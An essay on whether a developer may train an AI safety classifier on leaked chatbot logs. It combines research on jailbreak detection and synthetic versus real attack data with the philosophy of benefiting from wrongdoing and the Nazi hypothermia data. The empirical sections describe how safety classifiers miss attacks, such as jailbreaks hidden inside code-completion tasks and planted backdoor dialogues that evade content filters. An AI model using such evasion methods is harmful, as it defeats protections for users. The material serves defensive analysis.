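| *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* | Synthetic examples | Roblox rules | −59.3 |

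Real users' prompts made a large difference when the test also consisted of real users' prompts, and little difference otherwise. The large loss in the last row has a similar explanation, since only the synthetic examples covered Roblox's rules. Each kind of data seems to help most on tests that resemble it. A developer protecting a chatbot from the public should therefore give the 10.3 points more weight than the 0.1, because the classifier will face real users' prompts.

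None of these studies replaces real attacks with an equal number of synthetic or red-team attacks, which is the comparison an ethical review would need. Removing a source also leaves the classifier with fewer examples, which could itself explain part of the loss. The real prompts include harmless ones too, so some of the 10.3 points may come from learning how ordinary people write to chatbots. That would support using consenting customers' chats, but not criminals' chats. Direct comparisons of the three kinds of attack data are scarce, so a developer that cites a precise benefit from real attacks is probably relying on its own unpublished tests.

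Some evidence suggests that synthetic prompts can be harder than human ones. *NodeSyn* (2026) compared self-harm queries written by people, by a model in the usual way, and by a model following a more structured method. Across all the safety classifiers tested, the structured queries led to the most responses that broke the rules, although the rates stayed between 0.06% and 4.21%. Difficulty is useful in a test, but it doesn't show that the queries resemble what people in distress type.

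Public benchmarks, by contrast, are often too easy. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that in many public safety datasets a detector can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by vocabulary alone. They therefore had Claude rewrite blunt requests from 31 public red-team collections as a real person might type them, and write a harmless counterpart for each. A question about making counterfeit money became a question about which printer produces passable twenty-pound notes, and its counterpart was about stage money. Developers can evidently make such data at least somewhat less artificial without using anyone's private chats.

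A developer who tests only on synthetic data can't see what that data misses. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) deliberately trained an image classifier to do well on synthetic pictures and badly on real ones, and notes that the failure would be "invisible" to anyone who chose between models using synthetic pictures alone. The same could happen with a safety classifier, although it would be tested on chat logs rather than images. This is a good reason to keep some real attacks for testing. A test set can be far smaller than a training set, and its contents need not go into the classifier's weights.

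### Attacks that were not in the training data

A developer would need a steady supply of new attacks if classifiers recognised only those similar to their training data, but how well classifiers generalise varies widely. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised detectors with general-purpose models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. One detector, LLM Guard, caught many elaborate jailbreaks but none of the plainly worded requests about hacking or about chemical and biological weapons. GPT-4 caught 96.7% of the hacking requests and all of the weapons requests. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that the specialised detectors had learned the surface patterns of known jailbreaks. Training them on more logs of the same jailbreaks would probably have made this problem worse.

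Training on invented attacks also generalises unevenly. In *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), researchers trained three chat models to refuse attack-like instructions invented by another model. On one of them, Llama 3.1, the success rate of an automated attack called TAP fell from 36% to zero. The success rate of ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside another task such as completing code, fell only from 100% to 78%. Training on real examples of ReNeLLM might have closed the gap, but so might training on a synthetic example written by someone who knew how the attack worked.

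A larger model can often do what extra examples would. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models using between 32 and a million labelled examples. They measured error as the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmless example above a harmful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For one family of models and one type of probe, the error was roughly

E = F + (0.5 − F) × B / (B + D√N)

where N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labelled examples and B is a constant, about 3,400 in this case. F is the floor, the error that remains however many examples the developer adds. It fell from about 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.06 for the largest.

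For the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of about 0.076 with 10,000 examples, 0.060 with 100,000 and 0.059 with a million, so the last 900,000 examples barely reduce the error. These figures come from a task about recognising true statements, but model size affected the error floor in the same way on all six tasks, including jailbreaks. The formula also assumes that new examples are of the same kind as the old ones, so it doesn't measure the value of a new type of attack. A thousand more familiar flagged chats are worth much less than one that shows something new.

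### Why harmless traffic may matter more

Real data has its clearest benefit in setting a detector's alarm threshold, a step that uses only harmless prompts and no attacks. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, studied detectors that read a model's internal states. They set each threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts, using a tidy set of instructions written for training chatbots. One detector's threshold proved far too low for harmless prompts from real users, giving false alarms on between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model it protected.

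When the team reset the thresholds using real prompts, false alarms returned to about 5%, but the detectors caught fewer attacks. A linear probe on one Llama model caught 71% of them, down from an apparent 95%. With a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, no detector that read internal states caught more than 42% on average. A developer who tests only on clean, artificial prompts may therefore greatly overestimate how well their defence works.

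This result supports using ordinary customers' conversations, with whatever permission they have given, but not using leaked logs for the attacks they contain. A developer could also ask a few thousand volunteers to share some of their chats. Volunteers might not be typical users, but their chats would probably be closer to typical use than instructions written for a training set.

### How real logs mislead

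Examples that an attacker plants in a leak or on a forum are hard to filter out. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) tested three content filters on 2,000 planted dialogues designed to steer a chat model's later behaviour. The two filters that relied on word rules rejected none, and the third, a safety model, rejected at most 0.6%. The experiment concerned chatbots, but content filters would probably protect a safety classifier just as poorly when each planted item looks innocent. Knowing who contributed the data might protect the classifier better.

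Labels are another weakness. Few companies could have people read every flagged conversation, so automated judges do much of the labelling, and they make mistakes. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that a standard automated judge had marked as harmful and found that only three contained harmful content someone could act on. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to block much text that sounds alarming but is of no use for causing harm. Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attack examples can make a classifier worse, and recommend checking that each attack draws a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They left machine-generated attacks out of one version because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden topics.

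Logs also over-represent older attacks. Existing detectors flag most of the chats that get flagged, so a collection of them contains many attacks that the developer can already catch and few that slipped by. Popular jailbreaks appear thousands of times, while a new one may appear once.

Tehabsim and colleagues show that such an imbalance can weaken detection of other attacks. One of their detectors compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmful. They replaced 200 of the harmful ones with examples of a single type of attack. With one Llama model, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With a Mistral model, detection of the chosen attack fell from 44% to 32%, and detection of the others fell from 47% to under 10%. Other kinds of classifier may be less sensitive, but developers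 cannot assume that adding real attacks will do no harm. They have to test for each type of attack separately, since an average could hide the losses.

### What a fall from 4.4% to 3% prevents

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a month to get hacking help from the developer's chatbot. The classifier, trained on synthetic and red-team data, lets 4.4% through, consistent with the "less than 5%" Sharma and colleagues measured. Suppose also that adding the leaked database of a rival's logs would cut this to 3%. The 3% figure is an assumption, and a generous one given how little evidence there is.

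Using the leaked logs would reduce successful attempts from 440 a month to 300, a drop of 140, or nearly a third. The developer should adjust this estimate in several ways before using it in a moral argument.

Most importantly, the developer should compare using the logs with the best clean alternative, not with doing nothing. If another round of paid red-teaming would bring the attack success rate down to 3.2%, the logs would prevent 20 more successful attacks a month than red-teaming would. The developer could prevent the other 120 by improving the classifier without stolen data.

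Many successful attacks are also less serious than they sound. If only three in 40 gave the attacker something usable, as in Tehabsim and colleagues' small audit, then preventing 140 successful attacks would prevent about ten harms, and preventing 20 would prevent one or two. The audit covered other models and questions, so the true proportion could be much higher. The benefit also depends on what the attackers wanted. Having ten fewer people break into a former partner's e-mail is a real gain, but having ten fewer obtain usable instructions for a chemical weapon would be a far greater one.

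Attackers also try again after failing. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 23 attempts on average at the old classifier's 4.4% success rate and 33 at the new one's 3%. An attacker prepared to make 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once against the old classifier and a 78% chance against the new one. The improvement helps more if the developer also closes accounts after repeated flagged attempts, because many attackers then lose access before their thirtieth attempt.

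False alarms count against the new classifier. If it refused an extra 0.1% of a million harmless conversations a month, it would turn away 1,000 harmless requests to stop 140 attacks. Security students would probably get more than their share of those refusals.

The developer can weigh the benefit that remains after these adjustments against reading and using strangers' conversations. People who judge by outcomes will also want to know how many people are in the logs and how much risk each faces. The figure is still useful to those who think using the logs wrongs these users whatever the outcome, as an estimate of the benefit the developer would give up by doing without the logs.

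The developer can measure the gain from paid attacks or customers' chats by training the classifier with and without them. Testing the leaked database this way would mean using it, which is the act in dispute. Beforehand, the developer can at most run the experiment on similar data it has permission to use, to see whether real attacks help enough to make the leaked database worth considering.

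## Whether benefiting from a wrong creates a debt to its victims

Suppose training on the leaked database would let the developer's classifier stop attacks it now misses. The developer had no part in the break-in but would be better off because of it. Philosophers have argued about people in this position since at least 1973, when Judith Jarvis Thomson defended preferential hiring partly on the grounds that young white men who had wronged nobody had still profited from wrongs to black people and women. Others have since applied the idea to reparations for colonialism and the costs of climate change.

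The argument can lead to two conclusions. One is that the beneficiary may not use the gain at all, just as someone who finds a neighbour's stolen bicycle in their garage has to give it back. The other is that the beneficiary may use the gain but owes something for it. Even if a developer owes a debt for stolen data, then, it doesn't follow that nobody may use the data.

### Which gains come from a wrong

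Almost everyone gains something from somebody's wrongdoing, even if only through a long chain of accidents. In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry imagine that someone flies a plane into a building. A passer-by shelters from the smoke in a bar, meets a future business partner there and makes a fortune. He would not have the money without the attack, but Goodin and Barry don't think he has to give it up, because nothing the victims lost has passed to him.

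Nobody has a precise test for which gains count as proceeds of a wrong. Unterreiner, in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, considers two candidates. Counting every gain that would not exist without the wrong is too broad, since it would include a commuter's lottery win from a ticket she bought while a robbery held up her train. Counting only gains whose closest cause is the wrong may be too narrow, since it could exclude the gain of a man who finds a robber's dropped loot three weeks later, on a route he takes only because he has moved house.

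The leaked database is a fairly clear case, because the classifier would learn from the same records that the intruder took. Suppose instead that the rival's customers left after the break-in and signed up with the developer. The income from those customers would also depend on the crime, but the developer would hold nothing that the intruder had taken.

### Paying the victim back

The beneficiary-pays principle is the view that someone who innocently gains from a wrong can owe its victims something. Its best-known defender is Butt, in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*. In his main example, a woman hires a topiarist to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock and leaves £1,000 in payment. An enemy of hers swaps her note of instructions, so the topiarist cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour had also wanted a peacock and had written to the same topiarist offering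 £1,000, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home delighted and answers the door with the cash in his hand. The woman is there, and she explains what happened and asks for the money.

Butt thinks it would be wrong for the neighbour to refuse. Although the neighbour didn't choose to receive the benefit, he can choose whether to keep it. Butt compares him to someone who agrees that a bully was wrong to steal a child's ball and throw it over the fence, says he is sorry, but won't give the ball back. Butt argues that if we condemn a wrong, we should be willing to help undo its effects when this would leave us no worse off than if the wrong had never happened.

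In an earlier case of Butt's, which Unterreiner quotes, the person who gained from a wrong is not the person most able to help its victim. Four people farm an island, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year. One works hard and grows 700. Another secretly diverts the river to increase her own harvest, but does it badly, ruining her own crop and a neighbour's and doubling the fourth farmer's from 200 kilos to 400. The farmer who diverted the river then kills herself, and the ruined neighbour will starve unless somebody gives her 200 kilos. Butt says the farmer whose crop doubled should provide them, even though the hard-working farmer has more to spare.

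The wrongdoer should pay first, and the beneficiary owes no more than the gain or the victim's remaining loss, whichever is smaller. The principle requires beneficiaries to give something up only where this would lessen the harm, so it does not forbid benefiting from wrongs. On Butt's view, then, a developer that had innocently trained on the leaked logs would have a reason to pay the victims, but little reason to destroy the classifier for their sake if this did nothing for them.

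The title of Butt's paper comes from David Hume, who used the phrase when a contractor billed him for house repairs he had never agreed to. If Hume had to pay, tradesmen could repair any house in Edinburgh without asking and bill the owner. Butt replies that the debt need not be enforceable in court. A man by a pool who lets a child drown because he won't put down his drink deserves blame, whether or not the law could have forced him to act. The neighbour who keeps the £1,000 may deserve blame in the same way.

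Butt admits that audiences disagree about the hedge case, and that some people firmly deny that the neighbour owes anything. The case also differs from a data leak in an important way, because the woman lost £1,000 and the neighbour has what she paid for, whereas the people in the logs lost their privacy and the developer gained some accuracy. The developer received nothing from them that they could have used, which probably makes the debt feel weaker.

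### When nobody can hand the gain back

A developer can delete a file but can't return what a model has learned from it. Goodin and Barry's central example is also a benefit that can't be returned. A man of fifty, sorting his dead father's papers, finds proof that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. He learns that the applicant who should have had the place became a car mechanic, was in and out of jail, and has had a fairly unhappy life. The son can't give back his education, and nobody proposes to take away his diploma. Goodin and Barry hold that he did nothing wrong by receiving the benefit but must now give up its cash value, including the value of the income, status and contacts for which the degree was necessary.

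The name for this is disgorgement, which means giving up a gain that came from a wrong, whether or not the victim's loss was as large. Goodin and Barry bring out how it differs from compensation by changing the facts:

- A fire has destroyed the waiting list, and the victim could be any of 1,000 rejected applicants. The son must still give up the money, although it's unclear who should receive it.
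- Bribes secured places for ten students but displaced only one applicant. All ten must give up their whole gain. What is left after compensating the victim could pay for measures against bribery in the admissions office.
- The son's life went only slightly better for having gone to Harvard. He owes only that small gain, however badly the victim fared. The wrongdoer should cover the rest, and if that is impossible the public perhaps should.
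- The papers only hint at a bribe. If the son's gain was worth $100,000 and he thinks there is a 30% chance that it came from a bribe, he could give up $30,000. Goodin and Barry add that a person who prefers to err on the side of justice would pay in full.

Those who think that benefiting from a wrong creates a debt also accept that a beneficiary who has innocently come to depend on the gain may owe less if paying would cost more than the gain was worth. Lawyers call this excuse a change of position.

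Goodin (2013), in *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing*, recommends disgorgement for old injustices because it needs less information than other responses. It has the same practical advantage with leaked logs. A developer could use its own accounts to estimate what it had gained, but it would have to read more of people's messages to find out what each person in the logs had lost.

Disgorgement lets the developer keep the trained classifier in return for payment, but it is doubtful that a beneficiary must pay even when the victim needs nothing more. Barry himself presents a case that counts against this claim in another 2014 paper, *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, written with Wiens. Bill steals John's car, sells it and gives the money to Susan, who knows nothing of the theft. John then gets full compensation from Bill. Barry and Wiens think that Susan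 may keep the money. They seem right if the only question is what she owes John, but their answer will be less satisfying to someone who thinks that thieves should not be able to enrich their friends.

### Benefits that keep a wrong going

Barry and Wiens argue that an innocent beneficiary of a wrong owes its victims something if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains a wrongful harm, so benefiting does not create a debt by itself. They describe two ways this can happen.

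In the simpler case, the beneficiary holds something the victim has a claim to. If Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, John goes without his car for as long as she keeps it. The victim can also have a claim to the value of a thing after it changes form. If Bill instead keeps John's car and gives Susan his own old one, John has a claim to the old car, provided he can't recover his loss from Bill.

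The other way involves an unfair practice. For example, senior members of a law firm might make it harder for women to win promotion, and some men rise as a result without knowing why. No woman had a right to any particular post, but the men's promotions violate the women's claim to fair treatment. If the women later win a lawsuit, and the firm compensates them and reforms, the men no longer owe them anything, even though the men still benefit from the unfair practice.

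This explains the debt by a familiar rule, that people should not contribute to wrongful harm. It also explains why the businessman in the bar owes nothing. However, people often still disagree about what claims the victims have, and they have to settle that before they can say whether anyone is violating those claims. Barry and Wiens accept this. In their example, a company gains market share because a competitor bought up and closed a third firm, and they expect people to disagree about whether the company owes the closed firm's workers anything.

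It is fairly clear that a developer holding leaked chatbot logs must at least delete them, whatever good it hoped to do with them. The people who wrote to the chatbot did so privately and have a claim that strangers should not hold their messages. The developer leaves that claim unmet for as long as it keeps the logs.

What the developer owes after deletion depends on the kind of claim the writers had. If they owned their messages as they might own a car, their claim could extend to the value the messages added to the classifier, and the developer would owe them a share of what it had earned from that value. If they had a claim only to confidentiality, it might be enough to delete the file and make sure that the classifier can't reproduce anything from it. Confidentiality seems closer to what most users expect, since few have ever thought of their chats as something to sell.

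### Choosing to benefit

The people in these examples find out about the wrong after they have benefited. A developer looking at a file openly described as leaked already knows about the wrong, which changes the question a good deal.

Barry and Wiens also consider beneficiaries who learn of the wrong just as they are offered the benefit. A man at the law firm learns that he is about to be promoted and, at the same time, how the firm treats women. They think he should refuse, even if refusing would significantly harm his career and another man would then get the post in the same unfair way. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse training on the leak by saying that its competitors will do so anyway. Barry and Wiens add that someone who merely suspects something odd about a gift loses the right to plead a change of position later.

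Avia Pasternak goes further. As Unterreiner reports her view, people have a duty to victims not to benefit from the wrong done to them, so anyone who accepts an avoidable benefit commits a wrong of their own. Her example is a company that knowingly contracts with an overseas factory whose bosses violate the workers' rights. If the factory can't pay the workers full compensation, the company may owe them more than it made from the contract. On this view, the developer should not use the leaked logs, and if it does, it may owe more than its gain. In *Intending to Benefit from Wrongdoing*, Goodin and Pasternak argue that even some people who could not have avoided the benefit can do wrong if they form and act on certain intentions to profit from it.

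Unterreiner objects that Pasternak's duty would condemn people who fight the wrong. His main case comes from the film *Thank You for Smoking*, in which a tobacco lobbyist accuses an anti-smoking campaigner of wanting children with cancer to die because their deaths bring in donations. The campaigner does benefit from the harm tobacco companies do, and he could have taken a job in insurance instead. But it would be strange to make him give back his salary, let alone pay a penalty. The same goes for news organisations that gain readers by criticising an unjust president, and one could add the computer security industry, which would have no customers if nobody attacked computers.

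Unterreiner suggests that the difference depends on why people seek the benefit. He imagines a second campaigner who does the same work but keeps a diary in which he celebrates each rise in teenage deaths because it means a bigger salary. Only the second campaigner wrongs the victims, he argues. He bases this on the doctrine of double effect, under which people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect that they may not aim at. On his principle, people who acquire the proceeds of a wrong act badly if they mainly want to enrich themselves, and may act well if they use the proceeds against injustice.

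This is the account most favourable to safety work. A team that wants the logs in order to stop people from breaking into strangers' e-mail resembles the honest campaigner. But a company has no single motive. The safety team may want to protect people, while the sales team may want a better score to show to customers, and both will use the same classifier. A good purpose also doesn't justify using people's logs without their permission. The honest campaigner doesn't read patients' medical files without asking them, and the argument that defends his salary would not justify doing so.

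### Who meant whom to have the benefit

Parr (2016), in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, uses "tainted" more narrowly than usual, to describe a good that someone has because a wrongdoer intended them to have it. He compares two people who each have two eyes. One was born with both. The other was born with one, and her parents stole the second from an unknown victim. A doctor could painlessly move an eye from either of them to somebody blind. Although nobody can compensate the stolen eye's original owner, Parr thinks there is more reason to take that eye, because leaving it lets the parents' plan succeed.

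Parr also disagrees with Butt about who should receive the money. Suppose a thief steals equal sums from two people, gives one victim's money to an innocent recipient and spends the other's on wine. Under Butt's principle, the recipient should repay the person whose money she received and owes the other nothing. Parr calls this unfair, since the other victim is worse off only because the thief spent that money on wine. He thinks the recipient should treat the two claims equally and, more generally, that beneficiaries should favour the victims of injustice who have suffered most. For a developer, this could mean giving the money to people who were hurt more by a different leak, even if no company had gained from that leak.

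Parr makes an exception for particular objects. If the thief gives the recipient one victim's Picasso, it should go back to that victim. Private messages are more like the Picasso than like money, because the right to have them deleted belongs to the person who wrote them. The money a developer earned by using the messages is more like the embezzled funds, so Parr's objection applies more strongly to it.

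The test of intention gives odd results for data. An intruder who posts a rival's logs online may want to embarrass the rival and not care who trains on them. A developer's gain from training on them would be no more tainted, in Parr's sense, than a gain from luck. If the intruder had posted the same file to help other chatbot companies, the gain would be tainted. Unterreiner raises a similar objection with the case of a mob boss who leaves his criminal fortune in trust for his granddaughter. The boss's lawyer embezzles it and buys a chalet. The lawyer has frustrated the boss's plan, but surely has no better right to the money than the granddaughter.

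Others doubt that intention matters at all. In 1993 a man stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles during a match because he wanted her rival Steffi Graf to regain the top ranking. Barry and Wiens think Graf owed Seles no more than the other players who gained from her absence did. Butt disagrees about such cases, and thinks the neighbour with the peacock has even more reason to pay if it was his own mother who swapped the notes.

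### Accurate data about victims

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman raises a problem that exists whether or not anyone gains. Accurate data can reflect an injustice, and acting on it can make the victims worse off. An insurer might charge a woman more because her partner has beaten her, having correctly found that such women are at greater risk. Hellman argues that the insurer compounds the original wrong, and that this is a reason against the higher premium even though the figures are right.

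A classifier for hacking requests could also deny help to victims of hacking. Someone whose former husband has taken over her e-mail may ask how to get into an account without the password, how to tell who has logged in, or how to find hidden tracking software. If the people who made such requests in the training logs were often planning a break-in, a well-trained classifier will refuse her more often than most users, even though she is asking because of the kind of abuse it is meant to prevent.

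Hellman treats compounding injustice as one reason to weigh against others. An absolute ban on it would rule out much useful prediction, since many facts about people result partly from injustice. The concern applies equally to data from paid volunteers, so sourcing data ethically doesn't remove it. The developer can reduce the problem by adding harmless requests like those victims make to the training data and checking how often the classifier refuses such requests.

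### Reasons to doubt that there is a special debt

Robert Fullinwider devised the original version of the hedge case, in which a contractor paves the wrong driveway, to show that the neighbour who benefits owes nothing. The neighbour did not order the work, cause the mistake or cheat anyone, so on this view paying would be generous but not required.

Sceptics have several explanations for the other examples, which seem to count against their view. Barry and Wiens describe Fullinwider and Norbert Anwander as attributing such cases to restitution, the ordinary duty to return what belongs to somebody else. Susan should return John's car because it is John's, and would have to return it even if it had rolled into her garage in a storm. Carl Knight bases the duty on luck. He argues that people who have had good luck should share it with people who have had bad luck, and that a gain from someone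 else's crime is one kind of good luck. Fornaroli's *On corrective and distributive requirements* similarly concludes that the beneficiary-pays principle can be defended only as a principle about fair shares, not about repairing wrongs. Haydar and Øverland's *The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) takes a middle position, that a strong duty to give up the benefit arises only when certain further factors are present.

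Barry and Wiens reply to Knight that luck can't explain why Susan owes something to John in particular, rather than to everyone who has been unlucky. That is a good reply in the case of the car, but it is weaker for a developer that trained on the logs in good faith. A second, equally rich company that never saw the logs could also help the rival's users, and neither company harmed them. If the first company has deleted the file and the classifier reveals nothing about anyone, it is hard to say why the first should pay those users much more than the second.

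The sceptics' position is therefore somewhat plausible for innocent developers, who may have only the same general duty to help as anyone else with money and expertise. It does little to excuse a developer that knowingly uses data stolen by an intruder. That developer is itself reading and copying people's private messages, and those people can object to this whether or not benefiting from a wrong creates a debt.

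### How the accounts apply to the four batches

These accounts hardly matter when the developer is the only victim of an attack on its chatbot, because disgorgement would require the developer to pay itself. No one else has an unmet claim, and the attacker presumably didn't mean to improve the developer's defences.

Some flagged chats have other victims. If the man who wanted to read his former wife's e-mail succeeded, her claim is first against him. The developer gains very little from one conversation, so any debt it owes her for benefiting is also very small. The developer may have much better reasons to help her, such as the fact that its own chatbot gave him the instructions. If the developer wronged its users by overriding their choice to switch off training, it would not be an innocent beneficiary. Goodin and Barry note that wrongdoers must make up the victim's whole loss, even when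 it far exceeds their gain.

Most jailbreaks posted on forums wronged nobody, so using them creates no debt to victims. If the person who wrote a jailbreak had first used it to harm someone, the developer still learns from its wording, not from the harm. The developer is closer to the man in the bar than to the student at Harvard.

The stolen model is the only batch on which nearly everyone, including most sceptics, should agree, because its owner has a claim to the model itself. The owner still has the original, so returning a copy would achieve nothing. The closest equivalent to returning it is to refuse the offer, or delete the copy if the developer already has it, and in either case tell the owner. Parr's account gives a further reason to do this, because the stranger plainly intends the developer to have the model.

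The accounts differ most on the leaked database. The leak has many victims outside the company, the data came directly from the wrong, and the developer's gain may be worth a lot of money.

### What the developer would owe

Suppose the developer made reasonable checks and bought the logs from a broker for $20,000, with papers stating that the users had agreed. After the classifier is in use, the developer learns that the papers were false and that an intruder stole the logs. All the figures that follow are invented.

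The developer has to decide what its gain was. Three things might count:

- Revenue and savings. Without the logs, it would have paid $100,000 for another round of red-teaming, so it saved $80,000. The classifier also did slightly better than red-teaming would have made it, and this won a contract worth $40,000 in profit.
- Reputation. The developer now has a better name for safety. Goodin and Barry count status as part of the Harvard student's gain, so this belongs in the sum if it can be valued. Here, its only effect so far is the new contract, and counting it again would count the same money twice.
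- Public safety. The logs prevent 20 more successful attacks a month than red-teaming would have. This is probably the most valuable effect, but it goes to the people whom attackers would have harmed. The developer doesn't receive it and so has nothing to give up.

The gain is therefore $120,000. The users lost $500,000. The rival has paid them $420,000, the intruder has disappeared, and $80,000 remains unpaid.

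| Account | May the developer keep using the classifier? | What does it owe? |
|---|---|---|
| Butt | Yes | $80,000 to the rival's users; it keeps $40,000 |
| Goodin and Barry | Yes | $120,000: $80,000 to the users and $40,000 to something like preventing further leaks |
| Barry and Wiens | Yes, if this leaves no user's claim unmet | Deletion of the file, and up to $80,000 if the users' claims extend to the value of their data |
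| Pasternak | Her penalty is for people who choose to benefit, so it does not apply | $120,000 at most; possibly more if the developer had known |
| Parr | Yes, if it gives up any tainted gain | $120,000 if the thief meant buyers to have the logs, with the worst-off victims of any injustice coming first |
| Unterreiner | Yes, especially if it mainly wants to protect people | His principle adds nothing, but he accepts that victims may need compensation |
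| Sceptics | Yes, once it has returned or deleted what belongs to others | Only what any company in its position should do to help |

How much the developer owes can depend on what others have paid. If the rival had paid its users nothing, Butt's principle would require the developer to pay the full $120,000, and the wrongdoers, or perhaps the public, would have to cover the remaining $380,000. If the rival had compensated them in full, the developer would owe the users nothing under Butt's principle but would still owe $120,000 under Goodin and Barry's. Barry and Wiens add that a beneficiary may owe something to whoever compensated the victims. The rival could therefore ask the developer for a contribution, unless its own carelessness had let the intruder in.

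The $120,000 includes only what the developer saved and earned compared with red-teaming, so it already allows for the objection that the developer would have built nearly as good a classifier honestly. That objection can't cancel the debt altogether. Barry and Wiens discuss a firm that wins a government contract through a third party's bribe and would have won it anyway. They think the losing bidders still have a claim, and that the firm must at least accept a new round of bidding.

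If the developer were only 60% sure that the logs were stolen, the probability-weighted payment would be $72,000. Delivering the money would be harder than calculating the amount. If 2,000 users had unpaid losses, $80,000 would come to $40 each, and the developer would have to search their messages to identify them. Paying through the rival would be better, because it already has its customers' addresses.

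A developer that knew about the break-in before it trained can't simply pay $120,000 and use the logs. The accounts that let a beneficiary keep a gain and pay for it are mostly about people who received it innocently, and Barry and Wiens would have the developer refuse the logs at the outset. Pasternak's penalty also makes practical sense here, because a company that expected to pay back only what it had gained would lose nothing by using stolen logs and hoping nobody found out.

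## Whether using the data condones or encourages the wrong

Some critics would object to a developer using stolen data even if the developer gave up everything it gained. They think using the data encourages more wrongs of the same kind, or makes the user complicit in the original one. They would object just as much to a charity that gained nothing.

Four arguments of this kind recur in disputes over ill-gotten knowledge:

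1. Incentive: people commit more wrongs when they expect someone to reward them for the results, and using the results is a reward. Use therefore leads to more wrongs.
2. Complicity: anyone who contributes to a wrong, encourages it or endorses it shares responsibility for it, and using the results does at least one of these. The user therefore shares responsibility, even long after the event.
3. Expression: it is wrong to treat people's mistreatment as acceptable, or the victims as a resource, even if this leaves nobody worse off. Using the results treats them in this way.
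4. Integrity: people have strong reasons not to become more tolerant of serious wrongs, and relying on the results of a wrong tends to make them so.

The incentive argument rests on a prediction about what other people will do, so it fails wherever using the data does not lead to more wrongs. The other three arguments could hold even if nobody ever repeats the wrong.

### The Dachau hypothermia data

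Much of the debate has been about one set of records from the Dachau concentration camp. In 1942 and 1943, doctors there held prisoners in tanks of ice water, or left them naked in freezing weather, to find out how long German airmen could survive in the North Sea and how best to revive them. Caplan (2021), in *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, puts the number of prisoners at 300 to 400, about 80 of whom died.

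American scientists began using the surviving records as soon as the war ended, according to Pozos in *Nazi Hypothermia Research*. They compared the prisoners' cooling curves with records of US airmen who had come down in cold water, and cited the data in research on cooling patients for heart surgery. The Conversation's *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?* notes that from the 1950s to the 1980s, papers cited the data without indicating what it was.

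Scientists who later used the data had to defend doing so. John Hayward, a Canadian biologist who tested survival suits, used the Dachau cooling curve to estimate how long a suit would protect someone whose temperature was close to fatal. Rescue teams could use such estimates to judge whether a missing boater might still be alive. Cohen's *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments* quotes the defence Hayward gave to the journalist Kristine Moe for her 1984 article: "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world". Pozos, who ran a hypothermia laboratory in Minnesota, would not cool his volunteers below 36°C, so he planned to republish the Dachau data to fill the gap. Arnold Relman, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, refused to print it.

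This defence requires the data to be sound and irreplaceable, and there is reason to doubt both. In *Nazi Science*, Berger (1990) found critical shortcomings in the experiments' content and credibility. The Forward's *Robert Berger, Doctor Who Discredited Nazi Medical Research, Dies at 86* adds that he found evidence of falsification. Cohen gives the example of Sigmund Rascher, who ran the experiments and told Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, that prisoners took between 53 and 100 minutes to die. Rascher's own laboratory record showed times from 80 minutes to five or six hours.

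Pozos replies that trained scientists worked beside Rascher, and that later experiments on volunteers confirmed some of the findings, such as that another person's body heat is a poor way to warm someone up. But experiments on volunteers could probably have produced those findings in the first place. Even the most useful finding, that rapid warming works better than slow warming, did not depend on the prisoners. According to Pozos, another German doctor had found it in guinea pigs, and a Russian scientist had reported it in 1894. Only the experiments on prisoners could supply the last part of the curve, as people neared death, which is a real but narrow gap in knowledge.

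Berger's findings do not settle the moral question, because a murderer who was also a competent scientist could have kept perfect records. As The Conversation points out, poor study design, rather than the scientist's bad character, makes data useless.

### Rewarding the wrongdoer

Citations are among the few rewards scientists get for their research, so refusing to cite unethical experiments might discourage people from carrying them out. Cohen sets out this argument but finds it weak for the Dachau experiments. The doctors responsible are dead or too old to practise, and a scientist who experiments because a government pays or orders him to will carry on even if nobody cites him.

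Farahani and Janhonen (2024), in *Indignity of Nazi data*, worry that using Nazi data may teach future scientists that progress comes before human dignity. *When Research Serves Good Purposes* favours stricter rules on ill-gotten data as a deterrent, but would still allow some use. Deterrence seems plausible for an ambitious researcher tempted to neglect proper consent, but much less so for a state prepared to kill its subjects.

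The incentive argument is stronger when the wrongdoers are still at work. In 2005 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled on the use of intelligence that foreign officials might have obtained by torture. The case, A v Secretary of State for the Home Department, concerned foreign nationals whom the government had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. All seven judges held that British courts may not admit evidence obtained by torture, whoever did the torturing. But they accepted that the police may act on such information to prevent harm, for instance by searching a flat where a tortured prisoner has said there is a bomb.

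The ruling protects detainees and keeps the courts from lending their authority to torture. It does less to reduce the incentive to torture, because officials who order it often want to stop an attack, not to win a case in a British court, and police who act on their reports give them what they want. Acting on an unexpected tip about a bomb probably encourages very little torture, but a standing arrangement to receive another agency's reports, without asking how it gets them, creates a steady demand for information obtained by torture.

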